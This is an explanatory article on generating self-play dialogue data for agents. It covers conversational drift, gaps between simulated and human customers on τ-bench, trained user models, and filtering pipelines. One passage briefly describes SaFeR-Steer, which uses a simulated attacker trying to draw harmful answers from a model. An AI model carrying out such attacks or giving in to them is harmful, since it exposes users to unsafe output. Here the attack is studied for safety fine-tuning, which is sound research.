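Models can drift even when they have a task. Anthropic ran automated tests in which Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In about 13% of these interactions, the model still reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. Fifty turns is long for a training dialogue but not for an agent working on a complicated job.

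Kong and colleagues suggest that a dataset generated in closed loops may have lost variety before any model trains on it, which is plausible for long, open-ended conversations. But they didn't train a model on their transcripts, so the study doesn't show whether the lost variety would affect an assistant trained on them.

### When repeated generation adds variety

Feeding a model its own output doesn't always reduce variety. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite a sentence, then keep rewriting the result for 50 or 500 steps. At each step, the model received only the previous sentence and the instruction. The starting sentences came from 450 book chapters, film scripts and news articles.

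When the models always picked the most likely token, they soon got stuck repeating sentences. Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "We start with a prologue" and "We begin with a prologue". With random sampling, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 steps, depending on the source, and 104 to 163 in 500 steps. In the last 50 steps, 66% to 76% of the chains still produced sentences that were new to them.

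Longer starting sentences usually led to more variants, although the link was weak for film scripts. Alternating between two instructions also produced more variants. Some sentences still recurred when GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash alternated.

These results don't contradict the main study, because Geng and colleagues counted wordings, and the vocabulary of the long conversations grew too.

Their mathematics helps explain how variety can grow and shrink at once. Let X be the probabilities of the different sentences at some step, and P the effect of one more rewriting. The entropy of X, the same measure of spread that the Vendi score uses, can rise or fall from one step to the next. A chain that starts from one fixed sentence has an entropy of zero, so at first it can only stay the same or rise. But if X and Y come from two different starting sentences, then

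D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily the two can be told apart. Another rewriting may make each chain more varied, but it can never make the starting point easier to recover from the current sentence.

A dialogue avoids this limit if the program keeps sending the whole transcript, because the seed can still influence the next turn. If the program drops the oldest messages to save tokens, it may drop the seed too. Keeping the goal and persona in the simulated user's prompt at every turn prevents this and uses few extra tokens.

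### Keeping generated dialogues from narrowing

The best evidence for keeping dialogues short comes from a variation on the Claude test in which Anthropic allowed the two copies to end the conversation. They did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual phase. Letting them stop therefore prevented the worst drift but didn't make the opening more varied. Short dialogues also can't teach an assistant to handle long ones.

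Generating many short dialogues also lets a developer use many different seeds, and small differences at the start can matter. When Kong and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes random sampling, their runs differed only in the speakers' names and identifiers. Phi-4's runs still ended up 0.45 apart on average, further than at some higher temperatures. This is one model in one setting, but it suggests working on the seeds before raising the temperature.

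The evidence on whether fresh outside material prevents narrowing is mixed. Kong and colleagues inserted passages every 30 rounds, which diverted the conversation for a while, but then it returned to its earlier course. The models could easily ignore these passages because they were unrelated to the discussion and never entered the models' long-term memory.

New material may work better if it fits the situation. Li (2026), in *AutoPersonas*, studied a different kind of loop, in which a model repeatedly writes the next events in a fictional person's life. Over 40 simulated days, 79% to 88% of events repeated recent themes, depending on which of eight models wrote them. In a separate comparison, a system that supplied new events suited to the character cut repetition from 61.8% to 39.4% and raised the number of themes from 55 to 103. But Li's company sells this system and keeps its method secret,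 so others can't reproduce the result or tell which part of the system produced it.

Tool results, such as those from a flight search, could add information that neither model would have written. If the search shows that the evening flight is full, the agent has to offer something else and the traveller has to reconsider. This is a good reason to connect a real or simulated database, but the evidence is indirect because the agents in the main study had no tools. A developer could test the idea by generating the same dialogues twice, once with varied search results and once with fixed ones, then comparing how often the traveller changes plans and how many different solutions the agent offers.

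## How simulated users differ from people, and attempts to close the gap

Varied seeds and short dialogues help less if every customer writes like a chatbot. In most self-play data, a chatbot plays the customer. Developers usually create this role-playing user by prompting an ordinary assistant model to act as a person.

Companies train assistants to be clear, complete and agreeable, which makes them poor at simulating customers. A person who wants to rebook a flight might type "need to move my friday flight", wait for the agent to ask for details and then answer only half the question. A model playing the customer is more likely to open with a name, booking reference, new date and budget, all in full sentences, and to accept whatever the agent offers. An agent trained on such conversations gets little practice at asking for missing details or noticing that a customer is unhappy.

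Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested how far assistant training interferes with playing a user. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in only 39% of cases and tried to answer its own question in the rest. In another test, the assistant suggested doing something else, and GPT-4o kept to its original aim 71% of the time. In a third, it almost never ended a conversation where the real user had. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker assistant, did better on all three tests, so a better assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user.

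### The same tasks with people and with models

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The tasks come from τ-bench, a test in which an agent for an airline or a shop looks up and changes records while following company policy. Each task gives the customer a goal and some facts, and a language model normally plays the customer. For the human comparison, the researchers recruited people in the United States to play the customer, in three separate groups that each covered all the tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

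They compared the customers' behaviour along four dimensions, each made up of several simple counts.

| Dimension | What the researchers counted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length of turns, politeness, dashes, confusion about the role | GPT-4o wrote three words or fewer in 1% of turns, people in 29% |
| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words in the first two turns, people 32% |
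| Clarification | Hedging, certainty, questions, pushback | GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of turns, people in 7.3% |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, people in 8.4% |

For each count, M is the simulator's value and H is the human value. The agreement between them is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

Identical values score 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of turns and people in 15.3%, which scores about 48. Its rate of very short turns scores only about 7. The score for a dimension is the average over its counts, and the User-Sim Index averages the four dimensions with two further scores:

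USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

ECE, the expected calibration error, is the difference between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and its success rate with people, averaged over five levels of task difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulated customers' ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the three groups of people with one another gave 92.7, so ordinary variation among people accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. Simulators did worst on communication style, where none scored above 61, while people scored 87. Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, although OpenAI's models tended to improve.

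In the transcripts, these differences affect the agent's work. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and took eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. In an airline task, a person who saw the wrong booking twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised, then told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just identified as a different trip.

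Cooperative simulated customers make the agent look better than it is. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but it did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. In training data, the same cooperation would mean too few conversations in which the agent has to recover when a customer is vague or impatient.

The index has several weaknesses. It compares averages, so a simulator could score well even if every customer it played behaved like the average person. It detects behaviour by matching words and patterns, and it counts reactions to errors even in turns where the agent had not just made a mistake. The human participants were role-playing, with no real flight at stake. A GPT-5 judge also removed human conversations that it rated as poor role-play, and in a check of 51 conversations it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher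 had accepted. This filtering may have removed some of the messier human behaviour.

Zhou and colleagues also found that people disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly done in a third of those that passed. The check isn't necessarily wrong in all these cases, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record. But a developer who selects dialogues by this check alone may keep many that a customer would find unsatisfactory.

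### Which people the simulated user resembles

A simulator that matches the average customer may still match particular groups poorly. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied this with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had GPT-4o play both customer and agent in τ-bench's shop tasks, five times per task. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each success rate from 0% to 100%, and had the participants complete them with the same agent.

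The agent succeeded with American participants 45.2% of the time, close to its average of 50% with the simulated customer. But the two rates differed more when tasks were grouped by how often the agent had succeeded in simulation. On tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. The average difference across the six levels of simulated success was 15.1 percentage points.

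Some of the difference on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five attempts about a third of the time. So some tasks labelled 0% were probably easier than they looked, and people would have done better on them even if the simulator had been perfect. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, though it rests on only three tasks.

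The simulated customers predicted the agent's success less accurately for some groups than for others. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Part of the gap in calibration error comes from the gap in success, because the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design, which happened to be close to the first group's rate.

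Among people aged 18 to 34, the only age group in which the researchers compared countries, the error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Indian participants' overall success rate, 46.2%, was close to the simulated one, so the simulator's error for them was mostly in predicting which tasks would be hard. The agent chose the right action but entered the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The researchers didn't identify which features of people's messages caused the problems.

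The conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the agent was at fault in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%, often because of a misunderstanding or a request only partly carried out. An airline's agent will regularly face such mistakes, but its self-play data may contain few of them.

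### Asking the model to behave less like an assistant

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of turns with hedging rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the share with a dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The model also showed less emotion, despite being told to show frustration. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

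Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, telling the simulated customer to use polite phrases only once or twice in a conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. The researchers also gave the customer a name and city from a particular country, which reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, increased it for Kenyans by 8.6 and made almost no difference for Nigerians. The conversations contained no obvious national expressions or references, so it isn't clear what had changed.

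These were small tests, and a better prompt may exist. But the results suggest that a developer needs human conversations for comparison to know whether a prompt has helped.

Another option is to mix simulators with different faults. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and again found a large gap. The simulators missed some of the real users' behaviours and produced some that the real users didn't show. Combining two simulators with complementary behaviour reduced the gap, though the researchers present this as an initial step.

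### Training a model on what users wrote

A trained user model learns from real users' messages instead of relying on a prompt. Naous and colleagues trained one, UserLM, on ordinary conversation logs to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's.

A logged conversation with three user messages yields four training examples. In the first, the input is a short summary of what the user wants, and the target is the user's opening message. In the next two, the input also includes the conversation so far, and the target is the user's next message. In the last, the target is a special token that ends the conversation. Real users often stop writing without saying goodbye, so without this token the model would have no example of how to finish.

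GPT-4o read each conversation and wrote the summary, which the researchers call an intent. Intents are deliberately vague. For the flight conversation, the intent might include the user's wish to change a booking but leave out the date and the budget. A model trained without an intent is hard to steer towards a task, but one that receives every detail tends to copy the details out, which defeats the purpose of simulating a user.

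The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. After removing near-duplicates and setting some users aside for testing, the researchers had 343,951 conversations, which yielded just over a million examples. They trained UserLM-8b from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had no assistant training. Versions that started from an assistant model predicted real users' messages less well.

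The table compares UserLM-8b with GPT-4o as a role-playing user. The first row is based on how few words pairs of opening messages share.

| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity of first messages (%) | 74.42 | 94.55 | 94.01 |
| Words copied from the intent (%) | 7.68 | 2.69 | 1.68 |
| Ending the conversation where the user did (F1, out of 100) | 1.38 | 63.54 | – |
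| Likelihood of human authorship, according to an AI detector (%) | 3.31 | 80.21 | 90.15 |
| Staying in the user's role (%) | 38.85 | 93.95 | – |
| Keeping to the original aim (%) | 70.95 | 94.65 | – |

UserLM-8b was close to people wherever the researchers could make the comparison. The diversity score covers only wording, though, not the range of requests.

The researchers then tested how much the simulated user affects an assistant's results. As the assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 74.6% of the time when it also played the user and 57.4% of the time when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b repeated itself more, varied its pace and often added requirements of its own, such as a particular name for a function or a ban on certain built-in commands.

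Naous and colleagues regard 57.4% as the more realistic estimate. It may be, but they didn't run these tasks with people, so there is no success rate with human users to compare it with. UserLM-8b also conveyed only about 76% of the required information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. An assistant can't solve a problem if the user leaves out an essential number, and real users may or may not omit as much information.

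### Why two tests of UserLM disagree

UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below 21 of the 27 prompted models. The table shows where it lost points.

| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
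| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

Much of UserLM-8b's deficit came from how it handled information. Its turns averaged 4.8 strings that looked like order numbers, email addresses or other identifiers, compared with 2.6 for people. It expressed certainty in 10.6% of turns, ten times as often as people did. It sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer-service agent.

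UserLM's training may explain this. It taught the model to invent a plausible conversation from a vague intent, whereas a customer in τ-bench has to use the right order number, remember several conditions and fall back on a second choice if the first isn't available. Neither study tests this explanation directly, for example by comparing short and detailed instructions on the same tasks.

The two studies also compared UserLM with different groups of people. Naous and colleagues used messages from chatbot users who were mostly pursuing their own aims, while Zhou and colleagues used paid participants following written instructions. The studies' measures barely overlap. The index doesn't include the diversity of opening messages, where UserLM-8b did best, and Naous and colleagues didn't test whether a simulated user gets an order number right.

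So both results can be correct. UserLM-8b writes varied messages that resemble those of chatbot users, but it isn't a good stand-in for a customer with a detailed problem. The disagreement also makes GPT-4o's lower success rate weaker evidence that UserLM-8b is realistic, because a simulated user can lower an assistant's score by being confused as well as by being difficult. In the customer-service study, the agent also succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM-8b's limited ability to follow complicated role-play instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

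### Adding thoughts and difficult behaviour

Logs record what users wrote but not what they thought of the answer. A user may notice that a reply is incomplete and ask again in other words without saying so. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained user models to write a private assessment before each message, including a rating of the assistant from 1 to 5. The training conversations were real, again from WildChat, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the assessments added to them.

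The trained models' ratings agreed somewhat better with people's ratings than the prompted models' did. Across 909 conversations that people had rated, the correlation was 0.40 for a trained model with 12 billion parameters and 0.30 for a prompted model of the same size. For models with 27 billion parameters, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

The researchers also used 4-billion-parameter versions to train a small assistant by reinforcement learning. According to a Gemini judge, the assistant met 28.8% of the requirements in a set of real user requests before this training. It met 39.8% after training with a prompted user and a separate judge, and 41.4% after training with the new user model and its own ratings. Most of the gain came from training with either kind of simulated user, since switching to the new model and its ratings added 1.6 percentage points. Using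 the simulated user's own ratings more than halved the computation, because the program no longer had to call a separate judge.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, used thoughts that people had reported themselves. MIMESIS is a user model from Meta with a 4-billion- and a 9-billion-parameter version, and its training has three stages:

1. The model learns to predict the next human message, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections.
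2. It learns from 2,155 conversations in which users explained why they had sent each message and how they had reacted to the replies. The model writes a private thought first, then the message that the assistant will see.
3. It practises 24 simulation tasks by reinforcement learning. In one of them, it plays a customer who shows one of 13 difficult behaviours, such as judging the answer by a standard it never stated, adding requirements after the agent has made progress, or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

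In the difficult-customer task, a GPT-5.5 judge scores each conversation, and the reward is

r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

Here e measures whether the behaviour appears, p whether it comes at a suitable moment, n how natural it is, and c whether the customer stays consistent with the facts of the case. The program halves the reward if the model describes the behaviour instead of acting it out. Consistency has little weight, so a customer who ignores the facts could still earn up to 90% of the reward.

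The training may also exaggerate how difficult people are. GPT-5.6 found 862 instances of difficult behaviour in the 2,155 conversations, so at least 60% of them contained none, whereas only a third of the examples in the training task have an ordinary customer.

Phan and colleagues report that on τ-bench, the same GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time when three frontier models played the user. With MIMESIS and other purpose-built simulators, the rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users. But 63.6% is exactly the rate that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap could come from GPT-5.5 being a stronger agent. In that case, if MIMESIS matched the old human rate with the stronger agent, it would be harder to serve than real people are.

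MIMESIS-9B scored 80.2 on a version of the index without the user ratings, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5 and 91.8 for people. Most of its lead over GPT-5.5 came from reactions to errors and from the agent's success rates, and the possible mismatch between agents would affect the success rates. It scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 in communication style. Osim-8B, an older simulator trained on human conversations, scored 80.4 overall, so MIMESIS-9B's additional training on thoughts and difficult behaviour didn't raise the total on this test.

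A better simulated user should also lead to a better agent. The researchers trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS-9B, then tested both in eight environments with nine simulators that neither had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS-9B averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the one trained with GPT-5.5, and it scored higher with all nine simulators, by 1.5 to 4.6 points.

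Using the simulated user's private thoughts in training raised the agent's average further, to 31.1. After each conversation, another model turned the user's thought and next message into a short note on how the agent's reply could have been better. The training program then checked which words of the original reply became more likely once the agent had the note, and reinforced those words more strongly. The finished agent doesn't see the thoughts or the notes.

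The result shows that the agent didn't merely adapt to one simulator's behavior. But all nine test users were language models, so the result doesn't show that the agent serves people better. Showing that would require a trial like the one in which people used assistants trained on different simulators.

### Users who leave things out

Making a simulated user more difficult doesn't necessarily produce better training data. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated one kind of difficulty, missing information. They had a cooperative user model write each reply, then replaced some sentences with "[inaudible]" before the agent received it. They didn't train the user to resist the agent or tell it to be vague. The user's knowledge and goals stayed the same, so any change in the results had to come from the missing information.

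They trained Qwen3.5 agents by reinforcement learning, using either complete messages or messages in which each sentence had a 40% chance of being deleted. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rates on ToolWOZ, which involves travel and restaurant bookings, and on the shop tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. STAGPO is their own training method.

| Agent's training | ToolWOZ, complete | ToolWOZ, 40% missing | τ²-bench, complete | τ²-bench, 40% missing |
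|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 32.0 |
| Ordinary, complete messages | 85.5 | 74.6 | 53.9 | 41.2 |
| Ordinary, 40% missing | 85.9 | 74.8 | 47.1 | 39.2 |
| STAGPO, 40% missing | 87.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 42.7 |

Every agent scored several points lower or more when sentences were missing from the user's messages. Ordinary training with incomplete messages didn't prepare the agent for them any better than training with complete ones. On ToolWOZ the two agents scored about the same, and on τ²-bench the agent trained with incomplete messages did worse even when tested with complete ones.

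Telling the agent to ask more questions didn't help either. One prompt made it ask five times as often after a gap, but its success rate hardly changed. The researchers then examined 150 places in the conversations where a necessary detail seemed to have disappeared. Restoring the original message raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. A single request to repeat the message recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking after every gap recovered only 12%. The agent therefore has to recognise which missing detail matters.

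STAGPO addresses this by changing how the agent receives credit. Before each turn, the agent notes what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is trying to fill the gap. Ordinary training gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a useful question gets as much as a pointless repeated search. STAGPO finds turns where different attempts at the same task reached a similar situation, then gives more credit to the turns that led to better results.

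With 40% of sentences missing, this raised the success rate on ToolWOZ from 74.8% to 81.5% for the larger agent and from 72.0% to 76.8% for one with 2 billion parameters. With the notes but without the comparison between similar turns, the smaller agent reached only 60.1%. On τ²-bench, the larger agent's lead over the best alternative was within the noise.

The agents in this study also had the marker to show them where something was missing. A real airline's agent would get no such sign when a customer forgets to mention a second passenger. Every user was simulated, so the gains may not carry over to people who are vague, mistaken or inconsistent.

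### The return of human data

Hiding sentences requires no human conversations, but it doesn't make the remaining sentences more human. The methods that do make a simulated user write more like a person depend on human writing. UserLM learned from hundreds of thousands of real chats, and MIMESIS needed dozens of collections of human text, plus users willing to explain their thoughts message by message. Checking a simulator also requires people, as the study with 451 participants shows.

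Needing real customer messages to train a user model partly defeats the purpose of self-play, because an airline facing a cold start has none. It can use a model trained on general chatbot logs instead, but UserLM's results on τ-bench suggest that such a model may handle booking references and company rules badly. Naous and colleagues hope that developers who start from a general user model will be able to fine-tune it with less specialised data.

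The airline could also collect a small set of human conversations to check the simulator against, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. They advise covering both easy and hard tasks, and testing the simulator on different conversations from those used to improve it. The airline's test set should include customers who speak different varieties of English, because a simulator that matches one group may be inaccurate for another.

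## Filtering generated dialogues, and what filters miss

A more lifelike simulated customer makes the agent fail more often, so more of the generated dialogues contain mistakes. Developers filter the dialogues for these mistakes before training on them.

Filtering changes the proportions of what the generator produced. If q(d) is the probability that the generator produces dialogue d, and f(d) is the probability that the filter keeps it, the kept dialogues follow

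p(d) = q(d) f(d) / Σ q(d′) f(d′)

The denominator is the share of all dialogues that the filter keeps. If the generator never produces a customer who has lost her booking reference, q is zero for such dialogues, and p is zero too, however good the filter is. A filter can increase the share of a rare kind of dialogue only by rejecting other kinds. If 10 dialogues in 10,000 involve a lost reference, raising their share to 10% means cutting the dataset to 100 dialogues.

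Some pipelines also send a rejected dialogue or task back to the model with comments. The feedback changes q as well as f, so it can produce material that the first attempts didn't contain.

### Checks that a program can make

Pipelines usually run the fastest checks first, which leaves fewer dialogues for the slower ones. A format check confirms that the speakers alternate, that the conversation ended and that each tool call follows the required notation. A loop check looks for repeated messages or endless goodbyes like those in CAMEL. These checks seldom reject a good dialogue, but they also accept one in which the agent misquotes the fee in a well-formed sentence.

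Next, a deduplication program finds exact copies by comparing the text, and near copies by comparing word overlap or embeddings. It keeps only one of 50 nearly identical dialogues, so f is lowest for the kinds of dialogue that the generator overproduces. But a loose threshold can remove useful examples. Two rebooking dialogues may differ only in ticket type, yet need opposite answers because only one ticket allows changes.

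When the agent uses tools, a program can run each call and inspect the database at the end. For the airline, it would check that the booking shows the Sunday flight, that the charge is 40 euros and that nothing else has changed. Any wording or sequence of steps can pass if the result is right. But the check depends on a correct description of the expected result, and it ignores most of what the agent wrote. This is one reason people often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic verdicts.

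### Checks that need a model's judgement

A consistency check compares each turn of a dialogue with the dialogue's instructions and the earlier turns. It can reveal, for example, that the customer exceeded her budget or that the agent contradicted itself. A text search can catch a changed price, but finding most contradictions requires a language model.

The developer also has to decide how to combine the scores of individual turns. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated conversations about images in which a simulated attacker tries to get harmful answers. It kept a dialogue only if its least safe turn passed one threshold and its average helpfulness passed another. One unsafe reply is therefore enough to reject a dialogue, but a dialogue with one useless reply can still pass. Filtering, removing duplicates and sampling reduced about 105,000 candidates to 12,934 dialogues for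 fine-tuning.

An LLM judge or a reward model scores each dialogue as a whole. Suppose 30% of the airline's raw dialogues are good. The table shows what three different judges would keep from 1,000 raw dialogues.

| Good dialogues kept | Bad dialogues kept | Total kept | Share of kept set that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 270 good + 140 bad | 66% |
| 90% | 5% | 270 good + 35 bad | 89% |
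| 100% | 20% | 300 good + 140 bad | 68% |

If a judge accepts 5% of bad dialogues instead of 20%, the share of good dialogues in the filtered set rises from 66% to 89%. If it still accepts 20% of bad dialogues but keeps every good one, the share rises only to 68%. When most raw dialogues are bad, a developer therefore gains more from a judge that reliably rejects bad dialogues than from one that keeps every good one.

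Selection for diversity usually comes last, because the most unusual dialogues in a raw set are often broken. A program can repeatedly add the dialogue that differs most from those already chosen, as Surana and colleagues did with films. Even then, it may select bad dialogues that the judge failed to remove, since these can look original.

Researchers have studied these later checks less. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) surveyed the simulated environments in which agents train in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. They found well-established methods for checking correctness, but far less work on measuring diversity, complexity and fidelity (how closely a simulation matches the real thing).

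### APIGen-MT: checking the task before the conversation

*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these checks in a pipeline from Salesforce. The pipeline checks each task before the conversation starts, so that a failed conversation is less likely to come from an impossible task.

A model first writes the customer's request, the correct sequence of tool calls and the information the customer should receive. The tools come from the shop and airline in τ-bench, where 15 tools look up records and 13 change them. To find realistic sequences, a program follows random paths through a graph that links tools when one can use another's output. Each task then goes through four checks:

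1. A program confirms that all parts are present and that the tool calls are well formed.
2. It runs the calls in a simulated environment and records every change to the database.
3. Tests written in Python look for breaches of company policy, including those that arise only when actions are combined, such as returning and cancelling the same order.
4. Several language models judge whether the recorded changes fulfil the request, and the majority decides.

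If a task fails, the model that wrote it receives a summary of the reasons and tries again, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline. With this feedback, 70% of tasks passed, compared with 28% without it. To make harder tasks, the researchers combined several approved ones for the same customer, then repeated the policy tests and the model judgements.

GPT-4o then played the agent. At each turn, the simulated customer drafted four messages, criticised them and sent the best. This kept the customer closer to its instructions. The program kept a conversation only if the final database and the information given to the customer matched the approved task. About 67% of the conversations succeeded. The dialogues averaged six customer turns and seven tool calls.

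The program tried each task up to three times and kept all distinct successes, which favours easy tasks. A task that GPT-4o completes 90% of the time yields up to 2.7 dialogues on average, and one it completes 20% of the time yields at most 0.6. Tasks that it fails all three times drop out. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest using these failures by training on the contrast between failed and successful attempts.

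The largest model trained on the data, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded on 56.2% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 38.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. It did slightly better than GPT-4o, which had played the agent in the training dialogues and succeeded on 52.9%. This is possible because the dialogues included only GPT-4o's successes. However, the test used the same tools and policies as the training dialogues, and the researchers also trained the model on tool-use data from other sources. The main experiments don't compare models trained with and without each check, so they don't show which checks mattered.

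### Kimi K2 and newer pipelines

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from Moonshot AI, describes a pipeline that covers far more tools but relies more on simulation. The developers collected over 3,000 real tool descriptions from GitHub, had models invent more than 20,000 others, and created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools. Every task came with a rubric listing what counts as success, how the agent should use its tools, and what to check along the way.

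Language models played users with different communication styles. A simulator produced the tools' results, kept track of their effects and sometimes introduced partial failures. An LLM judge checked each finished dialogue against the rubric, and only the successful ones went into training. The process yielded tens of thousands of examples.

In this design, the judge relies on results that a simulator made up. If the simulated booking system confirms a seat on a full flight, the dialogue may still satisfy every item in the rubric. The developers acknowledge the limits of simulation and run some tasks, mainly programming ones, in real environments where tests check the code.

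The report gives no pass rates for this pipeline and no results with individual parts removed. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) complains that the developers of several leading models, including Kimi K2, release neither their synthetic data nor a detailed account of how they made it, so others can't easily build on their methods or compare against them.

Newer pipelines are designed to prevent some errors before filtering. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, also builds tasks as paths through a graph of tools. Every step uses a real tool and gets its inputs from earlier steps, so the tasks can't contain invented tool names or impossible calls. For another part of its data, a language model simulates the tools only after checking that each call has the required arguments, no invented ones, and values of the right type.

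An agent can pass a success check even if it repeatedly asks the customer for information it could have looked up. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a pipeline called Tracer, in which each simulated customer has an emotional state and can leave if the agent makes too little progress. A dialogue that ends this way counts as a failure even if the agent would eventually have succeeded.

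Small Qwen3 models scored 17 to 25 percentage points higher on the researchers' own benchmark after training on 1,958 Tracer dialogues. This before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting customers leave. A manual review found that 101 of the benchmark's 580 tasks needed correcting, even though the pipeline automatically checked whether tasks were valid. Such errors would make an otherwise exact success check give wrong results.

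### When an imperfect verifier is enough

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate a filter has to be in a simple case. A generator assigns one of two labels to each example and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier, meaning any filter that judges correctness, keeps correct examples with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. A new model then trains on what remains. With unlimited data, the new model makes no mistakes if

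p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If p is above this limit, called the breakdown point, the new model gets everything wrong. The breakdown point is 50% without a filter, where ψ equals φ, and rises to 100% with a perfect filter, where ψ is zero.

The condition is equivalent to (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means more than half of the kept examples are correct. The first judge in the airline table keeps 90% of good dialogues and 20% of bad ones, so its breakdown point is 82%, which is above the airline's error rate of 70%.

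An agent trained on those dialogues would still make mistakes. A classifier has to choose one label, so it can follow the majority and ignore the errors, but a language model learns the range of replies in its data. If a third of them misquote the fee, the model will probably do so fairly often. The theory also assumes that the filter judges each example independently, so it doesn't cover deduplication or selection for diversity.

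Feng and colleagues then tested the idea on computing the eigenvalues of small matrices, where answers can be checked. A model trained on 200,000 examples came within 1% of the right answer 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right in 60.4% of cases, but the model was poor at picking it out, and the candidate it rated most probable was right in only 19.2%.

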